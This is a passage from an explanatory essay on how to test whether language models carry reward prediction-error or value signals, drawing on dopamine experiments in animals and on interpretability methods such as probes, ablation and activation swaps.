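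A signal that responds only to good news is a particular risk with sparse autoencoders, because in many of them a feature can't go below zero. If a model represents a prediction error as a direction with positive and negative values, the autoencoder may split it into one feature for pleasant surprises and another for unpleasant ones. Each feature would fail the lottery axiom by itself. Researchers could instead test the difference between the two features, as long as they decide how to pair features before seeing the results.

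### Making sure the model does the subtraction

Probes create the opposite risk, that a model's activity will pass the test without containing a prediction error. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activity, so it can do the subtraction itself. If one direction in the activity represents the prize and another represents the expected prize, a probe trained to find prediction errors can give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. Its output will then satisfy all the axioms, even if the model never computes the difference.

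Single coordinates can pass for a similar reason. Suppose each coordinate's response is

$$\delta = a\,z + b\,m,$$

where $z$ is the prize, $m$ is the expected prize, and $a$ and $b$ vary randomly between coordinates. A prediction error has $b = -a$. If the weights come independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, about 2.4% of coordinates will be close enough to pass the test above, with its margin of a tenth. In a layer of 8,192 coordinates, that is nearly 200. Fresh data won't eliminate them, because each coordinate really does respond in this way.

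The researcher can estimate $a$ and $b$ for every coordinate and count how many have $b$ close to $-a$ and how many have $b$ close to $a$. Random mixing would produce about as many of each. If the model computes the difference between the prize and the expected prize, coordinates with $b$ close to $-a$ should be much more common. A similar control for probes is to train a second probe to predict the sum of the prize and the expected prize. If it works as well as the probe for the difference, the first probe's success doesn't show that the model represents the difference specifically.

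### From prediction error to TD error

Caplin and Dean recommend starting with the weakest conditions and then adding stronger ones. The axioms alone allow predicted reward to be any number, including one higher than the best prize in the lottery. A stronger version requires predicted reward to be the average of the prizes' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. An even stronger version requires the response to depend only on the difference between the reward obtained and the reward predicted.

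A TD error should also occur when the lottery is announced, because the odds are new information. If the model's estimate is zero points before it reads the odds, a 0.25 chance of winning produces an error of −2.5, and a win then produces +7.5. A 0.75 chance produces +2.5, and a win then produces another +2.5. The total is +5 in both cases because, without discounting, TD errors add up to the final reward minus the first estimate. A signal proportional to the error should therefore have the same total for every win, whatever the odds. A signal that appeared only with the prize would fail this test, although it could satisfy all three axioms.

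Testing how a signal changes with experience requires a record of earlier prizes, which stated odds don't provide. Dean makes this point about a model in which predicted reward is an average of past rewards, with recent ones counting for more. He sketches some conditions that such a signal should meet. Replacing an earlier prize with a better one should lower the response to the present prize, because it raises the expectation, and this effect should be smaller the further back the replaced prize is. These conditions could be tested in the games that Demircan and colleagues used. A researcher could change only one past score in the prompt and see how the TD-like feature responds to the latest result. This wouldn't require choosing a learning rate.

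### What a pass leaves open

The axioms define reward by its effect on the signal. Caplin asks whether the "rewards" and "beliefs" inferred in this way are what people normally mean by those words, and whether they would also predict behavior. For example, a prediction error with its sign reversed is higher for losses than for wins and rises with the odds of winning, yet it passes all three axioms as the prediction error of someone who wants to lose. Requiring wins to rank above losses excludes this case, but the researcher must then assume, from outside the axioms, what counts as reward.

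The quantity being predicted also needn't be reward, as the word-network task shows. The researcher should therefore repeat the lotteries with chairs in a room instead of points. A signal that responds equally to both is a general prediction error for numbers. A signal that responds only to points is more specific to reward, but it may still track only the points stated in the prompt.

Passing the axiomatic test also doesn't show that the model uses the signal. To find that out, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether that affects what the model does.

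## What do interventions on the signal prove?

Neuroscientists use optogenetics to change the activity of dopamine neurons. They add a gene that makes chosen neurons respond to light, then shine a laser on those neurons through an implanted fiber. Depending on the gene, the laser makes the neurons fire or stops them from firing. Drugs that affect dopamine act for much longer, so they can't show which burst of firing mattered.

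### Imitating a prediction error

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used a blocking procedure like that of Waelti and colleagues, but with rats. In blocking, the expected reward doesn't trigger a burst of dopamine firing, and the animal doesn't learn about the new cue. If the animal fails to learn because the burst is missing, then supplying the burst should cause it to learn.

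Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a lamp flashed with the sound, and the same sugar water followed. One group received one second of laser stimulation to their dopamine neurons with each delivery of sugar water. Another group received the same stimulation between trials. A third group received the laser pulses with the sugar water but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to them. The next day, the researchers presented the lamp alone and measured how long the rats waited at the spout.

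On the first presentation, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water waited longer than either of the other groups. Averaged over all three presentations, the difference between groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The effect was short-lived, perhaps because no sugar water followed the lamp in the test and the rats soon noticed.

As a control, some rats received the stimulation between trials. They would work for it just as readily but didn't learn about the lamp, so the timing of the burst mattered as well as its pleasantness. Stimulation might also have made the sugar water more valuable, which would create an ordinary surprise. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two equally liked flavors, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavor.

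In two further experiments, the sound came on but the rats got plain water or nothing. Rats normally lose interest when this happens. Those that received stimulation when the expected reward failed to come kept returning to the spout more than the others, and part of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. Their interest still fell somewhat, and the researchers suggest that the laser may not fully cancel the natural drop in firing.

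A burst of firing could have these effects by signaling that something is new or striking, so Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016) tested pauses in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*. According to Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, animals learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets, so they should have expected six when both cues came together. They got six, which makes the prediction error zero, but the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons while the animals ate the last three. The researchers also kept presenting one of the cues with its own three pellets as a reminder. Afterwards, the animals responded less to the other cue, as though they had received fewer pellets than expected. It is hard to see why weakening a novelty signal would make an animal lower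 its expectations.

Starkweather and Uchida also review experiments on choice. In one, when researchers silenced dopamine neurons just as a mouse learned the outcome of pressing a lever, the mouse became less likely to choose that lever again. In another, activating or silencing the neurons at the outcome shifted later choices, but doing so before the outcome did not.

### Separating the error from the prediction

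In TD learning's account, the burst of dopamine firing at a familiar cue is also a prediction error. But the burst could instead represent the prediction itself, which would make it a value signal.

Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment that tested whether dopamine firing carries a prediction of reward or an error in that prediction. Rats learned that a cue predicted reward, and were then given that cue together with a new one, followed by the same reward. The experimenters silenced dopamine neurons at the start of the familiar cue. If the firing carries the prediction, silencing it should make the reward surprising, and the rats should learn about the new cue. If the firing is an error, the prediction is stored elsewhere and silencing leaves it intact, so the familiar cue should still block learning. The rats did not learn about the new cue, as expected if the firing is an error.

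By itself, this result could mean that the silencing was too weak to have any effect. So the experimenters repeated the silencing in a second task, where a new sound came before the familiar cue and no reward followed. Rats normally start responding to such a sound because the familiar cue signals reward. Silencing the neurons at the start of the familiar cue prevented this. The same intervention stopped learning in this task but did not affect blocking in the other, as a TD error predicts.

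Starkweather and Uchida call the design compelling but raise two doubts. The silencing was brief, so a value signal might have recovered in time to block learning. Nobody recorded the neurons during the experiment, so the exact effect of the silencing on them is unknown.

It is also uncertain what the animal learns from an error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned associations between events, with and without reward. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even another cue without value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. A dopamine burst that drives learning may therefore signal an error in predicting events in general, like the error Demircan and colleagues found for a list of unrelated words.

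### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all. An animal can learn that a cue predicts reward by tracking how often reward follows the cue. It can also work backwards, by remembering after each reward whether the cue came before it. Bayes' rule converts one quantity into the other:

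$$P(\text{reward follows} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue came before} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{\text{number of rewards}}{\text{number of cues}}$$

Suppose that 10 cues each lead to a reward, and 30 more rewards arrive without a cue. A cue came before only 10 of the 40 rewards, a proportion of 0.25. Multiplying this by 40/10, the ratio of rewards to cues, gives 1, which is the correct probability that a reward follows a cue. Working backwards gives the animal fewer events to explain, because rewards are rarer than cues.

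In this account, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause. Jeong and colleagues compared it with TD learning in eleven tests, mostly by measuring dopamine release in part of the nucleus accumbens, where evidence for prediction errors is especially strong. The table gives six of the tests.

| Situation | Prediction from TD learning | Result in mice |
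| --- | --- | --- |
| Sugar water arrives at random times, for mice that have never had it | The response starts high and falls a little | It rose with experience |
| Some of these drops come after a longer wait | A smaller response, since early rewards are the better surprise | A larger response |
| The delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the cue falls | No significant change |
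| Reward stops following the cue | The response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking | It lasted well after they stopped |
| A second cue comes while the mouse is still waiting for the first reward | A dip | A weaker but positive response |
| One cue predicts a second, which predicts reward, and the laser silences dopamine neurons from the second cue to the reward | No learning about the first cue | Every mouse learned |

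ANCCR also reproduces blocking, the lifting of blocking, and the drop in responding that Chang and colleagues imitated. A successful intervention supports every theory that predicts its result, so the older interventions don't show which theory is right. Jeong and colleagues' own evidence has a weakness too. Calculating a TD error requires assuming how the animal divides its experience into states. They tested the conventional assumptions, and they accept that another set might fit their data.

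*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) tested what happens when mice receive extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine neurons responded to it less. When a second cue announced the extra rewards, neither response changed. ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference because it looks back from rewards to cues, and the original cue precedes a smaller share of rewards in both cases.

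TD learning can explain this result if the wait between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards make the wait more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement over the wait. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, they are further off during the wait, so the wait gains less value. Researchers are still developing the retrospective account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies it to forgetting and confirms that showing a cue without its reward suppresses the behavior but leaves the memory in place.

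### A circuit that computes the difference

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tried to find where the brain performs the subtraction. They first replaced reward with laser stimulation of dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, adjusted for each mouse to match its response to a drop of water. One odor was usually followed by stimulation, and another never was. Over many days, dopamine began to rise at the first odor and to dip when the expected stimulation didn't come. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

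Certain neurons in the same region, called D1 neurons, had meanwhile become more active after the first odor, as a value signal would. Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady pulses and rising or falling ramps. The D1 neurons' activity followed each pattern, while the dopamine neurons responded to changes in it, with a burst when stimulation began and a dip when it ended.

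Steady stimulation provided the most precise test. A signal for the rate of change should return to baseline while the input $V$ is constant. But a TD error with no reward and a discount factor below 1 should settle at

$$\delta = \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V,$$

which is below baseline, and further below for stronger stimulation. The dopamine response did just that. Since the mice had learned nothing beforehand, the circuit must perform this calculation without training.

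The last experiment used real water and a drug that quiets the nucleus accumbens. If this region supplies the predicted value, quieting it should make the neurons respond to expected water as if it were unexpected, leave their response to unexpected water unchanged, and weaken their response to the cue. Campbell and colleagues found all three results. The response to unfamiliar odors didn't change, so the drug hadn't simply made the neurons more or less excitable.

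Mesa (2026) reports other neuroscientists' reactions in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Nathaniel Daw said the result strengthens the prediction-error model. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, said it doesn't "totally rule out" his account, which also involves a difference between the present and the recent past. Kauê Costa wanted evidence that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. The experiments make a strong case that part of the dopamine system computes something close to a TD error. They don't show that all reward learning depends on it, and Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, doesn't claim that.

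### What ablation leaves open

Most interventions on supposed value signals in language models are much cruder than these. They set some activity to zero and measure the damage, which may be unrelated to value.

The way a model rescales its activity explains why zeroing an unusually large coordinate can do so much harm. Before most of its computations, a model such as Llama or Qwen divides the numbers at each position by their typical size:

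$$\text{size} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}$$

Suppose a position has 3,584 coordinates, one with a value of 300 and the rest with values of 1 or −1. Their root mean square is about 5.1. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces it to about 1, so after normalization every other coordinate is about five times as large as before. Later layers then receive input unlike anything in training, and performance on almost any task may collapse, whatever the large coordinate represented.

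Random coordinates are a poor control for coordinate size. If three coordinates in a layer are unusually large, a random 1% of the layer will include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. Xu and colleagues also used a next-token probe to choose a set of coordinates, and only 0.7% of that set were value neurons, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. This shows that not every trained probe finds the same coordinates, but it doesn't show what intervening on equally large coordinates would do.

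Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing the activity with its average, or with values from another prompt, so that its size stays normal. An even better approach is to test for the specific changes that losing a value estimate should cause, as Campbell and colleagues did with their drug. If a prompt tells a model that its answer was right, the prediction error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on a problem that it solves nine times in ten, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on a problem that it solves one time in ten. If removing the value signal sets both predictions to zero, both errors should rise to 1, so the response to the expected success should grow by 0.9 and the response to the surprising one by only 0.1. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

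### A prediction with a direction and a size

The dopamine experiments suggest how to test a prediction error in a language model that plays a game in its prompt. A researcher would change the signal just as the model reads an outcome, then look at the model's next choice. Demircan and colleagues zeroed their feature just before each choice, which tests whether the feature affects that choice but not whether the model learns from an error at the outcome.

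Suppose the model can choose A or B and values both at 0.5. It has just chosen A and received 0.5, so its prediction error is zero. The researcher raises the error signal by 1. If the model learns like a Q-learning program with a learning rate of 0.2, the value of A should rise to 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. A standard rule for turning values into choices, with a sensitivity of 3, then gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3\,(0.7-0.5)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.65.$$

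Lowering the signal by 1 should reduce the value of A to 0.3 and its probability to about 0.35. Smaller changes should have smaller effects.

| Change to the error signal | New value of A | Next choice is A, if the model had chosen A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.3 | 35% |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 0.6 | 57% |
| +1 | 0.7 | 65% |

The researcher can estimate the learning rate and the sensitivity from ordinary games before changing the signal. The researcher also has to use ordinary games to determine how large a change in the signal counts as "1". Campbell and colleagues matched their laser to a drop of water, and a researcher could likewise measure how much the signal differs between outcomes whose prediction errors differ by 1. Without that measurement, almost any shift toward A could pass for a success. The researcher can read the model's probabilities for "A" and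 "B" directly from its output, so even a shift of a few points is easy to measure.

Other signals would give different results. If the model had chosen B, raising an error signal should make B more likely and reduce A to 35%, whereas raising a signal that favored A would still make A more likely. A signal for how good the whole game is would raise the value of both options and leave the choice at 50%. Raising the error signal a sentence earlier, before the model reads the outcome, should have little effect, just as stimulating rats between trials had little effect.

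Damage to the model needs a separate check, because a model that can no longer track the game will also choose each option half the time. The researcher could start with values of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which make the probability of choosing A 86%. After the model chooses A and gets an ordinary result, raising the error by 1 should increase this probability to 92%, and lowering the error by 1 should reduce it to 77%. Damage would usually move the probability toward 50% in both cases.

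A tendency to repeat the last choice is harder to exclude, since it also favors the option the model just chose. The researcher can test for it by letting the model make another choice before checking its preference. Starting again from equal values, suppose the researcher raises the error after A, and the model then chooses B once and receives exactly the reward it predicted. The value of A is still 0.7, so the model should still prefer A, whereas a tendency to repeat would favor B.

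A negative result would be harder to interpret in a language model than in an animal. A rat has to remember what it learned from earlier trials, but a language model can reread them in its prompt. If the prompt records that choosing A earned 5 points, the model can recalculate A's value from the text at every choice, even if its earlier activity was changed. The signal might then be a real prediction error that plays no part in learning the game. Repeating the test while preventing later positions from using the written outcome would help distinguish this case from one in which the signal was never a prediction error.

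### Swapping activity between matched prompts

Adding an arbitrary amount to a signal may create activity that the model never produces by itself. Swapping in activity from another prompt avoids much of this problem. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, a source and a base, that differ in one respect, then replaces part of the model's activity on the base prompt with the same part recorded on the source prompt. If that part carries the difference, the model should continue the base prompt as though it had read the source prompt.

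What a swap can show depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose A gives 2 points in the base prompt and 8 in the source. Swapping all the activity at the number will probably change the next choice, because the activity includes the number itself. To isolate a prediction error, the researcher needs sources in which the reward and the error vary separately. In the base prompt below, the expected reward is 2 points and the actual reward is 5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6.

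| Source prompt | Error in source | New estimate if the swapped part is the error | New estimate if it is the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects 6, receives 9 | +3 | 2.6 (no change) | 3.4 |
| Expects 6, receives 5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.6 (no change) |

Each kind of signal should change in response to one source and not the other. Testing for no change is as useful as testing for change, because a part of the model that carries several things at once will change when it shouldn't.

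### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple program and proposes which part of the network plays the role of each of its variables. Here the program takes an expected value $V$ and a reward $r$, calculates the error $\delta = r - V$, and then calculates a new value, $V + \alpha\delta$. The researcher makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and checks whether the results agree:

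$$N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{\delta \leftarrow \delta(s)}(b)$$

The network $N$ processes the base prompt $b$ with the part $h$ set to its value from the source prompt $s$. The program $A$ processes the same base prompt with its error set to the value from the source prompt. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the two outputs match. If the program predicts no change for 80% of the pairs, a part of the network that has no effect on the output will score 80%, so a fair test needs many pairs where the program predicts a change.

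Researchers seldom know in advance which part of the network to swap, so they often search for the direction in the activity that gives the highest score. That search can find a direction that works for the wrong reason.

Swapping activity along a direction can make that direction look like a prediction error that drives behavior, even when the error never affects the model's choice on ordinary prompts. For example, a model might have two coordinates. The first always equals the prediction error, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the choice but is zero on every ordinary prompt. If the error is −1 in the base prompt and +1 in the source prompt, swapping along the diagonal direction, which combines the two coordinates equally, changes the base activity from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the choice changes in proportion to the difference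 in error.

Swapping both coordinates completely would reveal the mistake, because it changes (−1, 0) to (+1, 0) without changing the choice. A partial swap is suspect if it has an effect when the complete swap has none. But showing that a direction includes something later layers ignore isn't enough to dismiss the result, because that is probably true of many directions in a large network, including ones that affect the model's behavior. The claim depends on whether the variation found on ordinary prompts has the stated effect.

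A deeper objection is that the test becomes trivial if the rule matching activity to variables can be as complicated as the researcher likes. The rule could be a look-up table that lists the activity pattern for every prompt along with the values of the program's variables. When the test calls for a swap, the table can supply a pattern already known to produce the required output. The network would then pass the test for any program that produces the same outputs on ordinary prompts, whether or not it represents that program's variables.

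Even a simple rule can make this mistake with prediction errors. The new value can be written in two ways:

$$V + \alpha(r - V) = (1-\alpha)V + \alpha r$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old value and the reward, so a model can compute it without computing the error. Suppose a model does this, with $V$ in one coordinate and $r$ in another. If a researcher defines the error as the second coordinate minus the first and keeps $V$ fixed during swaps, the model's outputs will perfectly match the error-based program's predictions. They match because the researcher's rule performs the subtraction, as a probe can. In the earlier example, $V$ is 2 and the source error is −1, so the rule sets $r$ to 1. The model then computes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, as the error-based program predicts.

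One reply is to allow only rotations, in which the variables must lie along perpendicular directions. In this example, the swap along the error direction must then change both coordinates by equal and opposite amounts, so $V$ goes from 2 to 4 and $r$ from 5 to 3. The averaging model now correctly fails, because it computes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 instead of 1.8.

With this restriction, a researcher could miss a real prediction error that the model stores in a form no rotation can isolate. Jeong and colleagues faced a similar problem with TD learning, which can fit almost any recording if the states are flexible enough. In both cases, researchers can test the claim only after they specify which forms are allowed. An experiment could disprove the claim that a model holds a prediction error along a single direction in layer 34, but perhaps not the looser claim that some function of its activity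 behaves like a prediction error.

Two controls can show how much the matching rule contributes. The first is to fit the rule on some games and test it on others with different wording, numbers and option counts, which rules out a look-up table. A flexible rule might still pass by learning to do the calculation itself. The second control, repeating the whole search on a network with random weights, would detect this. An untrained network has no prediction error to find, so any match would come from the rule.

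## Could the signal be wanting, importance or confidence instead of value?

If changing a signal changes what an animal or a model chooses, the signal may represent value, but it may instead make an option attractive regardless of the reward the chooser expects. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine works in the second way. In their theory, dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, which draws an animal's attention and makes it approach and work for them. They call this "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving a reward, and from the learned prediction that the reward will come.

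Wanting, liking and expecting a reward usually go together, so they are hard to measure separately. A rat that works for sugar water wants it, but probably likes and expects it too.

### Pleasure without dopamine

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) measured liking separately by filming rats' reactions to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape when they taste bitter quinine. Newborn babies and apes react similarly. The researchers squirted each liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat could show pleasure without doing anything to get it.

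Researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve next to a full bowl unless someone feeds them through a tube. The analysis covered the 12 rats that did not start eating again. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum, and three of the eight had lost more than 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens. The damaged rats still showed as many pleasure reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and they showed more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

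These reactions could be brainstem reflexes, which might survive even if the rest of the brain no longer registered pleasure. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave the rats a new sweet drink and then made them ill, repeating the pairing three times. Afterwards, the damaged rats reacted to the drink with disgust, just as healthy rats did. Rats with a disconnected forebrain don't learn to react this way, so the reactions were more than brainstem reflexes.

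The switch also shows that rats with very little dopamine can learn a new value for a taste, which counts against the idea that all reward learning depends on dopamine. But these rats learned to dislike a taste they had liked, and Berridge and Robinson leave open whether the rats could have learned to like one they had disliked. Only three rats had the most severe damage, and one of them still showed as many pleasure reactions to the drink as before.

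Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, has the reverse effect. Rats eat avidly while the current is on, but they show no more pleasure at the taste than usual and perhaps a little more disgust.

Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces pleasure but later withdrew the idea. Prediction-error theories don't depend on it, because an animal can learn from a TD error without feeling pleasure. It is harder to determine whether dopamine makes a cue attractive or only signals what the cue predicts.

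### A cue can predict without attracting

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage for eight seconds, and then food drops into a tray elsewhere. Some rats, called sign-trackers, run to the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, run to the tray and wait. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers find the lever itself attractive.

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) used two lines of rats, one that reliably became sign-trackers and one that became goal-trackers. Both lines learned at the same rate, so if dopamine release at the lever encodes a prediction of food, it should grow equally in both.

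The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of five rats from each line over six days. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, much like the shift that Schultz and colleagues saw in monkeys. In the goal-trackers, neither response changed significantly. Ordinary rats that were sign-trackers or goal-trackers showed the same difference.

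Flagel and colleagues then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, and tested them without it in an eighth. Rats from the sign-tracking line had not learned to approach the lever. Rats from the goal-tracking line went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received the drug, so they had learned the prediction while on the drug.

However, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* describes experiments that blocked two types of dopamine receptor separately, and one of them, D1, was also necessary for learning to goal-track.

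The recordings also fit more than one theory. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* counts them as evidence for incentive salience, because two groups of rats that made the same prediction had different dopamine responses. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* interprets them to mean that sign-trackers learn from a dopamine prediction error and goal-trackers learn some other way. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* develops a similar idea with two learning systems. In a sign-tracker, the lever becomes attractive as it becomes predictive, so recording dopamine while the rat learns can't show which of the two changes the dopamine reflects. A better test would change how attractive the lever is without letting the rat learn anything new.

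### How a disgusting cue became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran such a test in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Whenever one lever appeared, a rat soon got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

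The researchers then injected the rats with hormone-like drugs that made them crave salt, which they had never done before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, although salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. After their salt balance recovered, the salt lever partly lost its appeal.

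A simple TD learner can't do this, because it stores one number for the lever and updates it only when a new outcome produces a prediction error.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula that allows such a reversal. It replaces the reward $r_t$ associated with a cue by a reward that also depends on the state of the body:

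$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$$

When the body is in the same state as during training, the factor $\kappa$ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary value. An appetite raises $\kappa$ above 1 and satiety lowers it, but only for the relevant reward, so a need for salt does not change $\kappa$ for the sugar lever.

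For example, suppose the salty taste was worth −1.3 in training, nothing follows it, and the new appetite raises $\kappa$ to 5. Multiplying the taste's value by $\kappa$ gives −6.5, which would make the lever even more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, gives +0.31, so the lever becomes mildly attractive at once. A TD learner would still value the lever at −1.3. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would need to taste the salt eight times in the new state before the lever's value rose above zero.

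Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a reward stays good or stays bad, and addition when it crosses from one to the other. Addition would keep three unpleasant strengths of salt in order, whereas flipping the sign would make the worst one the best. But the formula doesn't fix $\kappa$ in advance, so it explains how an instant reversal is possible better than it predicts how large the reversal will be.

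One experiment distinguishes TD error, value and incentive salience by when each should peak. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. TD error should be largest at the first cue, which is the first sign that sugar is coming. Value should be highest at the sugar, because rewards further in the future are discounted. Incentive salience should peak at the second cue, just before the reward, when the rats most often poked their noses into the sugar dish. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, strengthened the response to the second cue in particular. The recordings show dopamine's effect on another region, so they don't show what the dopamine neurons themselves signal.

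### Replies from reinforcement learning

Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the prediction-error account, replied jointly with Berridge in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014). They agree that the salt experiment rules out only one kind of value, the kind a model-free learner uses. A model-free learner stores only how good or bad a cue has been. A model-based learner stores what the cue leads to and works out what that is worth when needed. If the lever reminds the rat of saltiness, and saltiness is now good, the lever should attract the rat.

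Ordinary model-based learning doesn't fully explain the result, because the rats had no memory of salt tasting pleasant. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the brain must somehow value a predicted taste according to the body's present needs, even if the need is new.

*Reward Bases* offers a simpler mechanism. The learner keeps a separate value $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as salt or sugar, and weights each by the present need for it, $m_i$:

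$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

When the weight on salt changes, so does the value of every cue for salt. The learner doesn't have to imagine the outcome or taste salt again.

*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-trackers stay attracted to a cue after its reward loses value, which seems at odds with the salt experiment. Dayan and Berridge suggest two reasons for such differences. A bodily need may change a cue's value more directly than a learned aversion does. Long training may also lead the animal to expect something like "tasty food" instead of a particular food, and "tasty food" stays attractive after the particular food loses its value.

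Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that dopamine release at a cue for food fell soon after rats had eaten their fill, without any new pairings of cue and food. We would expect this if dopamine signalled incentive salience, but also if it signalled a prediction error calculated from up-to-date values.

Another reply is that brief bursts of dopamine carry prediction errors, while its slowly changing background level sets how hard an animal works. Mice with a genetic change that keeps dopamine high do spend more effort on levers where food takes more work to get. But a general rise in effort wouldn't explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their behavior toward only one of three levers.

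Dopamine may not be necessary for salt craving. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The salt experiment is therefore better evidence that a cue's attractiveness can change without relearning than that dopamine causes the change.

### Confidence and payoff

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the rats' facial reactions, so it is hard to say what would count as liking. The other distinctions still apply. A signal that predicts success may be confidence, the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A signal that makes later processing draw heavily on some part of the text may mark that part as important. A signal that influences choices may be motivational, like wanting, without estimating reward.

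A quiz with different stakes can separate confidence, value and importance. In this table, importance is the gap between the best and worst results.

| Question | Confidence | Value | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, 2 points if right | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 2 |
| Hard, 10 points if right | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 10 |
| Easy, 2 points if right, minus 20 if wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 | 22 |

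Each quantity ranks the questions differently. Confidence is the same for both easy questions, value is highest for the hard one, and importance is highest where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Xu and colleagues defined value as the chance of a correct answer, so the label "confidence neurons" would fit their results just as well as "value neurons". The emoji-maze study came closer to separating value from confidence, because its directions distinguished right answers from wrong ones when confidence was similar. However, it didn't test confidence against a stated payoff.

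Researchers could run this test with an existing probe or feature, changing only the points in the prompt. If the signal represents value, it should rise with the prize in proportion to the model's confidence. Raising the prize from 2 points to 10 adds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to the value of an easy question, where confidence is 0.9, but only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the value of a hard one, where confidence is 0.3. A signal that only added confidence to the number of points would rise equally for both.

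### Large losses and large gains

A large loss matters as much as a large gain, so a signal for importance should respond strongly to both. Suppose a prompt announces results $r$ of −10, −1, +1 and +10 points, all equally expected. The researcher can fit the signal $s$ with

$$s = a + b\,r + c\,|r|.$$

A signal for the reward itself has a positive $b$ and a $c$ of zero, while a signal for importance has a $b$ of zero and a positive $c$. If $b$ and $c$ are equal and positive, the signal responds to gains and ignores losses, as a single SAE feature might if it can't go below zero. If a game has no losses, $r$ and $|r|$ are always equal, so no analysis of that game can distinguish reward from importance.

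The negative self-reports in the maze study are hard to explain with a pure importance signal. Comparing large and small gains and losses would show whether that study's directions also track how much is gained or lost.

### Making a good outcome bad by instruction

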